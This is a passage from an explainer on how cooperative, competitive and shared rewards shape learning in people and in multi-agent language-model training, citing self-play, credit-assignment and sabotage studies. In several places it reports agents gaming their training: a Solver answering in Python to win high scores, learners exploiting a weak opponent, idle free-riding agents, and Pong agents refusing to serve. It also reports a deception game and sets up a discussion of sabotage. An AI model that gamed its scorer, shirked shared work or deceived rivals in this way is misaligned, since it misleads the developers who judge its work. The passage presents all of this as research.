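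Hilk found that the complexity of the task made no significant difference to the results. This does not count against the payoff explanation, because a complex essay can still be a task for one person.

### The quality of the studies and the authors' stake

The Johnsons had a stake in the answer because they developed a method of cooperative teaching, worked from a Cooperative Learning Center at the University of Minnesota, and ran some of the experiments that reviews like theirs combine. Hilk's review is not fully independent either, because David Johnson supervised it and it built on the Johnsons' database of studies. Kyndt and colleagues were a separate team, so their result, which also favours cooperation, is a useful check.

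Johnson and Johnson (1984), in *The Impact of Cooperative, Competitive, and Individualistic Experiences*, described how they tried to make their own experiments fair. A typical study lasted three weeks. They assigned students to the structures at random, with equal numbers of each sex and a balance of ethnic groups and abilities, and gave everyone the same materials. Three teachers each taught every structure for a week, so that a gifted teacher could not give one structure an advantage. The teachers had at least 90 hours of training and followed a daily script, and observers checked every day that they were teaching each structure correctly.

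These are strong controls for classroom research, but the teachers knew which structure they were using, and the researchers expected cooperation to work best. Three weeks may also be too short to show whether an advantage lasts after the novelty wears off.

Hilk rated the studies for quality and found no significant link between a study's rating and the size of its effect. That makes it less likely that poor older studies inflated the averages enough to produce the whole advantage. However, quality ratings would not reveal bias from an expectation that most of the researchers shared.

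These results are also difficult to apply to AI agents because "cooperative learning" often means a whole method of teaching. Hilk lists five components of the Johnsons' version: linked goals, individual accountability (each student has to answer for their own learning), mutual help, training in social skills, and time for the group to discuss how well it is working. Only the linked goals are a reward structure, so some of the measured advantage may come from the training or the discussion, which a shared reward for AI agents would not provide.

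The results can also depend on whether researchers score the group or each person. Hilk found that cooperation's advantage over individual work varied with this choice. Suppose four students each independently know half the answers to a test, and their group gets a question right whenever at least one member knows the answer. The group will score about 94%, although nobody has learned anything. A team of agents can beat a single agent in the same way, so a developer has to test each agent alone to find out what it learned.

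### Two motives that cancel

Competition looks less harmful when researchers study its effect on performance without comparing it to cooperation. In *The competition–performance relation*, Murayama and Elliot (2012) combined the existing studies and found no noteworthy relation between competition and performance overall. This fits the 1981 finding that people who compete do about as well as people who work alone.

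Murayama and Elliot's explanation is that competition strengthens two goals with opposite effects. *Motivational dynamics underlying competition* defines a performance-approach goal as the aim of doing better than others, and a performance-avoidance goal as the aim of not doing worse than others. The approach goal tends to improve performance and the avoidance goal tends to lower it. For example, a student in a spelling contest may practise harder because she wants to win, but she may also be so worried about coming last that she can't concentrate.

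The effect along each path is the product of the effects at its two steps. The table uses invented numbers, in standard deviations, to show how the paths can cancel each other out.

| Goal | Effect of competition on the goal | Effect of the goal on performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| doing better than others | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| not doing worse than others | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |

The two products add up to zero, although competition has changed both motives. Suppose a contest frightens one student more than it excites him, raising his approach goal by only 0.1 and his avoidance goal by 0.5. His total is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. For a confident student with the opposite pattern, the total is +0.08. An average of zero can therefore combine gains for some people with losses for others.

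Murayama and Elliot supported the model with a second meta-analysis and three new studies, each of which defined competition differently. The link from competition to the goals is easier to establish than the link from the goals to performance, because researchers can randomly assign people to a contest but usually measure their goals with a questionnaire. A student who is already doing well may be more likely to aim for first place. The three new studies controlled for many other variables, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

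In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to play a card game that measures risk-taking, either in competition or not. The competitors were more physically aroused, but on average they took about the same risks as the others, and their heart and blood-vessel responses did not lean towards either eagerness or threat. The averages alone can't show whether two opposing motives cancelled out or neither was strong.

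Competition may also be associated with motives outside this model. In *Peer cooperation and competition are both positively linked with mastery‐approach goals* (2025), students who reported more competition among their peers were also more likely to want to master the material, which the researchers had not expected. This correlation doesn't show that competition caused that desire.

### Why an equal opponent helps a network learn

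When a network plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Early in training, this matters because a learner that loses every game learns nothing from the losses, as in group-relative training. If a win earns +1, a loss −1 and the chance of winning is p, the variance of the reward is

4p(1 − p).

The variance in results is zero when the learner always loses or always wins, and highest, at 1, when it wins half its games. The learner therefore gets the most information about which moves lead to wins by playing an equal opponent.

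*SPIRAL* compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model trained against the fixed opponent won none of its games after 16 training steps, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. At the same three stages, the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

Training against the fixed opponent improved reasoning less, and progress levelled off. Too little variation in results explains the slow start but not the later plateau, because the variance is still 0.94 at a 62.5% win rate. The developers suggest that the model had learned to exploit that opponent. If a poker opponent always folds a weak hand, a learner can earn reward by bluffing without learning anything else. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it soon learns to stop folding and the bluff no longer works.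 Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves.

*SPIRAL* trained models on noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation over resources. It then tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics and general reasoning, none of which appeared in training. For comparison, it also trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores.

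| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation for all five models. The three "base" models, which had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, gained eight to eleven points. The other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore partly bring out abilities that other training would also bring out.

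Poker could help with algebra if it teaches habits that both need. A player with the worst card can work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, and a student can solve an equation by working through the possible cases in the same way. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in the trained model's writing. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems require them. The skill might transfer through these shared habits, but the figures don't prove that the habits caused the higher scores.

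### How much of the gain comes from competition

Li and colleagues measured the gains from imitation and then from self-play, on a larger set of games. One AI system wrote 26 new games, and a second reprogrammed each one from its written rules, so that the researchers could reject any game whose two versions behaved differently. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating Qwen3-32B's play raised the average score from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then added only 2.4 points. For three other models, self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

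Most of the gain therefore came from copying a stronger player's reasoning, and much of that gain didn't require a game. When Qwen3-4B-Base imitated the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, it reached 60.8. The self-play gain also depended on the algorithm. With *SPIRAL*'s method of calculating the baseline, two of the four models ended slightly below where they had started. Li and colleagues' method, which combines information from many similar games, avoided this decline.

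One copy of a model can also compete with another by setting problems for it. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write instructions as the Challenger and carry them out as the Solver. A separate model scored the answers. The Solver's reward was its score, and the Challenger's reward was the negative of the Solver's average score, so the Challenger earned more by finding instructions that the Solver handled badly.

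The Challenger's instructions got harder over time. After 500 rounds, it generated a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. In some runs, though, the game degenerated into nonsense. One Solver answered most questions in Python code because the scoring model gave such answers high scores.

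Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, for the quality of the instruction and the answer together, and gave it to both roles. Call the Solver's average original score V and the average quality score Q. The rewards become

Solver: V + Q
Challenger: −V + Q.

The two V terms cancel, so the rewards add up to 2Q and the game is no longer zero-sum. The Challenger still gains when the Solver does badly, but both now lose reward if the exchange turns into nonsense.

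Kuba and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions on which another model judges which of two answers is better. Against its original version, the model won 40.1% of comparisons after zero-sum training and 40.6% after training with the quality score. An unchanged model would win about a third against itself, since ties are possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions gave 40.9%. Training that last model further with the quality score raised its win rate to 43.1%, while further zero-sum training lowered it to 40.0%. These differences are small and come from one test, but they suggest that a purely zero-sum reward was not the best even for teaching a skill.

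None of the three projects reported testing whether the models became less helpful or honest outside the games. Kuba and colleagues measured only how well the model followed instructions. Li and colleagues measured reasoning and success in games. *SPIRAL* came closest with a game called Truth and Deception, in which its model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. But the win rate measures skill at the game, and a model trained only on noughts and crosses reached 79.9%. A later section discusses whether models that learn deception in a competition also use it elsewhere.

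### Which human results should hold for networks

Among people, cooperation ranks first, and competition and individual work rank about equal. That ranking depends partly on motives. Hilk describes a common explanation, that students encourage teammates whose results affect their own and work harder to win their teammates' approval. A training algorithm updates a network after each batch of attempts whether or not anyone has encouraged it. So there is also no need to expect a network to have the two motives Murayama and Elliot describe, or to expect those motives to cancel each other out.

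Payoffs alone could still lead a network to play as if it feared losing. Suppose a bold strategy wins half its games and loses the other half, while a cautious one always draws. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, both strategies average zero. If the developer changes the score for a loss to −2, the bold strategy averages −0.5 and the cautious one still averages zero. Training would then teach the network to play for a draw.

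Giving up can also have a technical cause. *SPIRAL* found that with a simpler update, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Noise in the updates seems to have been the cause. The player who moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so its wins are weaker evidence of how well it played. The model kept reasoning at length when the update used a separate baseline for each role, which accounts for this advantage.

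Sharing parameters also removes one of the main drawbacks of competition. In a classroom contest, a student who finds a better method has a reason to keep it from her rivals, so they learn less. In *SPIRAL*, the program passes only a player's move to the opponent and keeps the reasoning private, but training uses both players' games to update the same network, so a method learned from one side's play becomes available to both. Separate networks trained against each other would lack this advantage, because each would have to learn the other's methods from its moves, much as a student does.

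The result from Stanne and colleagues is more likely to carry over to AI agents, because the reward structure can explain it. When agents need one another's work, as when one gathers data that another analyses, a competitive reward gives the first agent a reason to do its part badly, and a shared reward removes that reason. On a task that one agent can finish alone, the difference between the two rewards should be smaller, and an agent may learn more by competing against a well-matched opponent.

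We don't yet know whether it does. None of the three projects trained the same model on the same tasks under cooperative, competitive and individualistic rewards, and *SPIRAL* left cooperative games to future work. A fair comparison would also have to keep the difficulty equal. Otherwise, self-play could produce better results only because the opponent improves, and a cooperative task that became harder at the same rate might teach the model just as much.

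### Explaining to a partner

Learning by explaining seems to be the part of the human advantage most likely to have an equivalent in networks. Hilk cites research by Webb in which students learned more when they explained their reasoning to a classmate or listened to a classmate's explanation. Watching a partner can also help. *Relatedness as a contextual catalyst in motor learning* describes studies in which people took turns practising a movement and observing. They learned at least as much as people who practised alone, with half the physical practice.

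Within a single attempt, a language model can benefit from explaining a step to a partner, because the explanation becomes part of the input for its own answer. Whether training reinforces explaining depends on the reward. Explaining takes time and helps the partner, so the helping rule applies. At w = −1, a useful explanation lowers the explainer's reward, so competitive training would discourage it.

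Some evidence suggests that training can make explanations clearer. *SPIRAL* cites work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) in which adversarial training between a model that writes solutions and one that checks them made the solutions easier to follow. Finding out whether a model that learns to explain also gets better at solving problems alone requires a separate test without a partner.

There is stronger evidence for the benefit of listening. In Li and colleagues' study, a small model improved far more from imitating the written reasoning of a model eight times its size than from self-play afterwards. The small model needed access to the larger model's reasoning but no shared reward. Among agents with separate parameters, cooperation might help mainly by giving them an incentive to share their reasoning.

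Copies of one model have less to learn from each other than students do. Students in a group know different things and can correct one another's mistakes, but two copies with the same prompt will often make the same mistake and accept each other's explanations. In the Jigsaw classroom method, each pupil studies a different part of the material and then teaches it to the group. A developer could similarly give each agent different documents, so that each has something to explain to the others.

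## Sharing rewards: free-riding, credit and the best mix

A shared reward gives people and agents a reason to help one another, but it also weakens the link between what each does and what each receives. Suppose every member of a group receives the group's average result. An hour's work adds 10 points to the group's total, but the effort is equivalent to a loss of 4 points for the worker. In a group of n, the worker receives 10/n points for that hour, so the worker's net gain is 10/n − 4 points.

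| Group size | Worker's share of the 10 points | Gain after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |

If all five members of a group work, each receives 10, minus 4 for effort, and ends up with 6. If one stops working, the average falls to 8, but that member made no effort and keeps all 8. Everyone faces the same choice, so members who care only about their own reward will all stop and end up with nothing. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a social dilemma.

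When each member receives the group's average result, working can still leave a member worse off in a large enough group, because members share the gain from their effort but each bears the cost alone. This happens even though averaging gives every member's result equal weight (w = 1), which under the helping rule seems to make working worthwhile in a group of any size. If the group also shared the cost, each member would gain (10 − 4)/n from an hour's work, which is always positive. Free-riding of this kind therefore depends on a private cost. People always have one because they can't share their tiredness, but an AI agent has one only if its developer penalizes it for something, such as the number of tokens it writes.

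### Loafing and accountability in people

Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found an average effect of about 0.44 standard deviations. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual output, when the task mattered to them, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly.

Splitting the reward explains only part of this. In some of the best-known experiments, people were asked to shout or clap as loudly as they could with no money at stake. People also try harder when an observer can measure each person's noise, even though this doesn't change anyone's share of a reward. A large part of the cause seems to be a human motive, concern about how others will judge them.

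Teachers can use the same concern to make group rewards work. *Research on Cooperative Learning and Achievement* (Slavin, 1996) compared studies of pupils learning in groups. When teachers based a group's reward on the sum of what each member had learned, usually measured by individual tests, the median effect on achievement was 0.32 standard deviations. The median was only 0.07 when teachers rewarded a single group product, such as one completed worksheet, or gave no group reward.

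The pupils' incentives could explain the difference. If the group hands in one worksheet, the quickest way to a good mark is for the ablest pupil to fill it in. If the mark depends on tests that each pupil sits alone, the ablest pupil has to explain the work to the others. Individual accountability may not explain the whole gap, because the methods that did well differed from the others in more than the reward, and Slavin had developed some of them. But the explanation requires only that pupils respond to the marks, so the result is a good candidate for carrying over to agents.

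Paying people partly for their own results and partly for the group's may not combine the benefits of individual and group rewards. In *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness*, Wageman (1995) studied about 150 teams of technicians at Xerox, whose work was individual, collective or a mixture. Wageman introduced individual rewards, group rewards or a hybrid of the two. Teams did best when both their tasks and their rewards were purely individual or purely collective. The hybrid teams performed poorly, worked together badly and were less satisfied.

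One possible reason is that technicians with two kinds of target have to keep deciding which one to work towards, and colleagues may decide differently. A network trained on a mixed reward receives a single number, so it doesn't have to interpret the scheme. Wageman's result is therefore weak evidence against mixed rewards for agents, and mixed rewards often do better in the experiments described below.

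### Why trained agents go idle

A neural network doesn't get tired, and splitting a reward equally among agents need not weaken their training. Group-relative training divides rewards by their spread, so cutting every reward to a fifth leaves the advantages unchanged. Agents therefore lack the simple incentive to free-ride, unless the developer penalizes each one separately for the tokens it uses.

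Agents that share a reward often go idle, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Difficulty with credit assignment explains much of it. Suppose one agent's contribution varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, and a better choice would raise it by 3. If the agent works alone, training has to detect a difference of 3 against noise of 5. In a team of nine such agents whose contributions vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 5 × √9 = 15. The better choice still adds only 3, so training needs roughly nine times as many runs to detect it with the same reliability.

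An agent can also earn more reward for a while by staying idle. In a kitchen with two agents, for example, one may have learned to deliver six soups while the other still acts at random. The pair delivers five soups when the second agent moves about and gets in the way, and six when it happens to stand still. A shared reward will therefore teach it to stand still, although with more practice it could have helped the pair deliver nine.

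*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes free-riding between language-model agents. In a system called ReMA, one agent plans how to approach a problem and a second carries out the reasoning. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing at intermediate steps, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers. The researchers measured how strongly later reasoning depended on each agent's steps, and found that the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner after training, but not before. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies helped only partly. Since the blank steps led to wrong answers, training seems to have failed to connect the two, rather than to have found a clever way of saving effort.

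A team can earn a high reward even when one member does little. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained pairs of small language models to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Both cooks received the same reward for each delivery, and each had its own small set of trainable parameters. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything it needed to make soup alone. Training raised the pair's deliveries from 0.2 to 6.8 per game, but one cook did most of the work. The other chose to wait 72% of the time, and the two never passed each other anything.

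The waiting cook was capable of more. When Mao and Perrault tested each cook alone in the same kitchen, one delivered four soups and the other two. These figures also suggest that the pair divided the work less unevenly than it seems. If the games are comparable, the busier cook working alone would have delivered about 2.8 fewer soups than the pair, so its partner may have contributed something when it wasn't waiting. Mao and Perrault checked the cooks' roles on only one training run.

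In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per game there, and neither cook could deliver any alone. The reward rule was the same in both kitchens, but the cooks passed things to each other only in the kitchen where they had to. This is consistent with Stanne, Johnson and Johnson's finding that cooperation beats competition when people depend on one another's actions.

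Waiting is not always a sign of free-riding. Mao and Perrault also trained seven agents to gather apples from six patches, where apples grow back only while at least one is left. Untrained agents with the same available actions stripped every patch about halfway through the game. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, which would look like laziness to a developer who measured only waiting. But two or three patches usually survived to the end. The total harvest rose only from 77 to 98 apples, so measuring the harvest alone would miss most of the change.

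Performance also fell when agents shared parameters. When both cooks used the same trained parameters, the pair made 2.3 deliveries instead of 6.8. In Cleanup, a game in which someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, seven agents with shared parameters collected almost no apples, while agents with separate parameters divided into cleaners and eaters and collected about 93. Each comparison used a single training run. The results suggest that copies of one model can struggle to take different roles, at least when their instructions don't assign them.

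### The difference reward

A developer can make credit clearer by asking what the team would have achieved without a given member. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = team result − team result without agent i.

Suppose three agents look for bugs in a program, and the team's result is the number of different bugs it finds. Agent A finds bugs 1, 2, 3 and 4, agent B finds bugs 4, 5 and 6, and agent C finds bugs 1 and 2, so the team's result is six.

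| Agent | Own count | Shared total | Team result without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Rewarding every agent with the team's total would give C as much as B, although C found nothing new. Rewarding each agent for its own count would give C credit for repeating A's work. Under the difference reward, C receives nothing until it finds a bug that the others missed. If it finds bug 7 instead of bugs 1 and 2, the team's total rises from six to seven and C's reward rises from zero to one.

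The team's result without C does not depend on what C does, so anything C does to raise its difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. Like a baseline fitted to one agent, the difference reward therefore keeps the incentive of w = 1 and removes much of the noise from the other members.

This reward depends on what the other agents do, so it doesn't measure who deserves praise. A found the most bugs but receives only 1, because C also found two of them and B found a third. If C looks elsewhere and finds bug 7 instead, A's reward rises to 3 for the same work. The rewards also may not add up to the team's result. If three agents each carry out one necessary step of a task worth 10 points, removing any one of them loses all 10, so each receives 10, for a total of 30.

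The main practical obstacle is working out what would have happened without a given agent. In the bug search, a program can recount the list without that agent's entries. In a long conversation, the other agents would have said different things, so the developer has to rerun the task without each member in turn, which means up to nine extra runs for each attempt by a team of nine.

### Paying for useful information

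Language-model agents affect one another mostly through messages, and it is hard to tell from a final result which message helped. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CoSIR and a task in which a program can calculate the value of each message. A team has to choose the best of four options, each rated poor, average or good on five attributes. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to share what they know.

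From the ratings an agent has seen or heard, the program calculates how probable each option is to be the best. It then adds up how surprised the agents would be to learn the correct answer:

team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows).

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this sum. Suppose only one agent knows that option A is rated good for safety, and option A is in fact the best. If sharing this raises the probability that each of two teammates gives to option A from 1/4 to 1/2, each teammate's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating it is worth nothing, because everyone already knows it. This value is a difference reward for a single message, since it compares what the team knows with and without that message.

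Agents could exploit such a score by inventing ratings that happen to favour the right option. The program therefore rewards a statement only if it is true and the speaker had seen or heard it, and it penalises inventions. It doesn't penalise a supported statement that temporarily points teammates towards the wrong option, such as a poor rating for the option that is best overall. An agent can also earn a reward for requesting a rating that a teammate holds, and the size of the reward depends on how much a truthful answer would help. Finally, each agent answers privately, and the program scores it on choosing and adding up correctly given what it knows. This resembles Slavin's individual accountability, because an agent can't rely on its teammates to get that answer right.

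For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models in the same environment, rewarding only the team's final result. They then tested all the models on seven other tasks that require agents to collaborate. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, out of a maximum of 700.

| Model | Before training | Reward for team result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
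| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

CoSIR beat the team reward by an average of 3.0 to 3.6 points per task, a modest advantage but consistent across the three models. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of giving credit for messages, because CoSIR also rewarded the private answers and the team-reward method did not.

The agents' conversations changed less than one might expect from the reward. On a test in which each agent holds some private facts, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of those facts, up from 68.5%. Across three of the tasks and all three models, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%. But the share of conversations in which an agent withheld useful information, the failure that the reward most directly targeted, stayed at almost 19%.

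### Help that nobody sees

Credit is hardest to assign when the agent that benefits doesn't know that anyone helped. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free for you. They studied such gifts in a very small game where two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent receives 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each agent receives a further point if both doors are open. To earn that further point, the agent that opens its door first has to drop the key for the other, which can't tell whether anyone has held the key before.

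An agent loses almost nothing by giving away the key, since it has no further use for it once its own door is open. A sensible person would work this out from the rules before the game began. Nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for teams, all did worse at opening both doors than agents that moved at random. Some learned to open their own doors and keep the key, and others stopped picking it up. One of the nine, COMA, estimates what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This idea is closely related to the difference reward, but COMA's estimates became unstable.

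Agents trained by a simple form of reinforcement learning often opened both doors when each agent's input included its own last action, although the more elaborate algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested still failed. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference. An agent with no record of having dropped the key can't easily learn that dropping it led to the later reward. For a language-model agent, the equivalent record would be a log of its own earlier messages and commands.

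Malenfant and Richards also varied the reward for the simple learners that had succeeded. The agents never succeeded together with only the reward for their own door. They succeeded far less often with only the joint reward than with both, presumably because they had to complete the whole sequence by chance before they received anything. A bonus for dropping the key after use made them learn faster, but with a penalty for holding on to it, they learned to avoid the key altogether. The best of these rewards therefore combined an individual part, which taught the first steps, with a shared part that made the gift worthwhile.

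### Varying the weight on others

In several older experiments, researchers varied how much agents gained from one another's results. For *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two separate networks to play Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player who missed the ball always lost a point, and the other player received a reward that the researchers varied from +1 to −1. If a miss counts as a result of −1 for the player who misses and 0 for the other, this is the same as varying w from −1 to 1.

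| w | Hits per rally | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| 0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| 1 | 655 | 393 |

Full cooperation was best for keeping the ball in play, but rally length did not rise in proportion to the weight. At w = 0.5 the rallies were slightly shorter than in full competition, and at 0.75 they were more than fifty times as long. The players had both learned to move to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across. They managed this only in some rallies, so the averages for w = 0.75 and full cooperation are very uncertain.

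The last column shows an unwanted effect of the scoring. At w = 0 and above, no agent could gain a point, so the best score came from not playing. The agents learned not to serve, and play resumed only when the program made a random move for them. A developer who trains a team using only penalties may get agents that avoid starting work.

OpenAI Five used a weight of this kind on a much larger scale, with a setting called team spirit. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each of the five players on a team received

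(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward,

where τ is the team spirit. At τ = 0 each player kept its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five received the same. Since a player's own reward is also part of the average, the equivalent weight on one teammate is w = τ/(5 − 4τ). The helping rule then gives the smallest benefit to a teammate that justifies giving up one point.

| Team spirit | Equivalent w | Teammate must gain more than |
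|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A setting of 0.8 sounds almost fully cooperative, but a player still counts a teammate's point as worth less than half of its own.

OpenAI began with a team spirit of 0.3 and later raised it to 1, or to 0.8 in a second training run that reached the same level of skill. In a smaller experiment on early training, players with no team spirit improved fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. According to the developers, a beginner needs clear feedback on its own fighting skills, and sharing adds noise from four other beginners. They expected full sharing to be best late in training, because the aim is for the team to win, but did not test this. The best mix probably depends on how much the agents have learned.

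The developers also briefly tried setting team spirit at random for each game and telling the players its value. They hoped this would encourage both selfish and selfless styles of play, but dropped the idea when it didn't seem to help. A model that reads its reward rule in words might use this information better, but the attempt shows that agents told the weight during training won't necessarily learn to adapt to it.

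In both experiments, all the agents had the same weight. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different social preferences, using a measure from psychology. Each agent had a target division of rewards, expressed as an angle. An angle of 0° meant everything for itself, 45° meant equal shares, and 90° meant everything for the others. Its training reward was its own score minus a penalty for how far the actual division was from its target. This differs from w because an agent at 45° loses reward when the others get far more than it does, even if the total goes up.

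The researchers trained populations of 30 agents to play an apple-gathering game and Cleanup in groups of five. The table shows the average total score and then a measure of equality, from 0 if one agent gets everything to 1 if all get the same.

| Population | Apple gathering: total, equality | Cleanup: total, equality |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0° | 588, 0.90 | −10, 0.16 |
| all at 45° | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
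| all at 90° | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |
| varied, average 45° | 764, 0.95 | 6, 0.38 |
| varied, average 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |

Identical altruists earned the highest total reward in apple gathering, but they divided it unevenly. Each agent wanted the others to have the reward, yet someone had to collect it, so a few agents specialised in collecting and took most of the apples. In Cleanup, the varied population with an average of 75° earned more than three times the altruists' total and divided it much more evenly.

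McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps agents learn more general skills. Their comparison supports this less strongly than the table suggests, because they did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The population in the last row may have done well because its average target was just short of complete altruism, rather than because its targets varied. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where variety made little difference to the totals. The best preference differed between the two games, and making every agent completely altruistic was not reliably the best choice.

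A single weight also isn't enough for an agent that belongs to a team inside a larger organisation. Radke and colleagues' *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) divides the reward into three parts, for the agent itself, its team and the whole system, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose an agent earns 6, its team averages 4 and the whole system averages 2. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its reward is 1.2 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.8. If the last weight were zero, the agent would gain nothing from helping other teams. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), proposes tuning the weights automatically, so the developer doesn't have to fix them in advance.

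### Human groups and trained teams

Findings on people and agents match more closely here than on any other effect of reward structure. In both cases, researchers changed the rule for sharing a reward and observed how the group behaved, and the payoffs explain much of the result. Pupils and agents both contribute more when their own part counts separately. Cooks in a shared kitchen and players on a sports field both work together most when the task requires it. The causes partly differ, since people loaf to save effort or because nobody is judging them, while agents go idle mainly because the training signal doesn't separate their contributions. Wageman's hybrid teams are also an exception to the pattern.

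The match is in behaviour under a given reward, which is much less than a shared disposition. Tampuu and colleagues tested each pair of Pong players together, in the game they had trained on. A player from the cooperative pair may have learned to make things easy for its partner, or only to stay at the top of the screen and hit the ball straight. Researchers could find out by pairing it with a player trained to win, on a screen where that routine doesn't work. McKee and colleagues' agents played in changing groups, but always with agents from the population they had trained in.

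Chen and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their agents disclosed more in new tasks where no program was scoring their messages, so some habit of sharing outlasted the reward. But none of the seven tasks gave an agent a good reason to keep a fact from another agent, so a model that had learned to tell everything to anyone in the conversation would do as well as one that had learned to inform its teammates.

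## Withholding help, sabotage and deception when rewards are relative

The agents that Chen and colleagues trained never had a good reason to withhold facts from one another. A relative reward, which depends on how an agent compares with others, creates such a reason. Under the harming rule, an agent gains from harming a rival when −w × h > c, where h is the rival's loss and c is the agent's own. An agent usually loses nothing by withholding a fact. Sabotage takes time and a lie can backfire, so an agent gains from them only when beating the rival is worth more than the time or risk.

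### Prize gaps and sabotage

Economists call it a tournament when an employer ranks workers against one another and pays them by rank. The usual example is a promotion that only one of several colleagues can win. A worker can move up either by doing better or by making a colleague do worse, and a larger gap between the prizes increases the reward for both. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argues that more equal prizes therefore reduce uncooperative behaviour, and concludes that some equalising is efficient. This supports the belief of many personnel managers that more equal pay reduces disharmony, although the best workers may resent earning little more than the rest.

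*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) models the argument as a game small enough to solve. Three workers compete for one large prize, and the two losers each get a smaller one. A worker's output is their effort plus luck, minus the sabotage by the other two. Luck is equally likely to take any value from −60 to 60. A worker loses e²/70 points for effort of e and s²/20 points for sabotage of s.

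If all three behave alike, one more unit of either activity raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. When the gap between the prizes is Δ, that is worth Δ/120 points. A worker who wants as many points as possible adds effort and sabotage until the next unit costs exactly that much:

2e/70 = Δ/120, so e = 7Δ/24

2s/20 = Δ/120, so s = Δ/12.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Average output per worker |
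|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 | 21 | 6 | 21 − 12 = 9 |
| 144 | 42 | 12 | 42 − 24 = 18 |

Sabotage destroys four sevenths of what the workers produce, but each worker's chance of winning is still one in three. Output still rises as the prize gap widens in this example, because sabotage has a higher cost than effort. If the cost of sabotage were only s²/40, output would fall instead. Helping both rivals produce one more unit each lowers a worker's expected prize by Δ/120 points, so workers have less reason to help as the gap widens.

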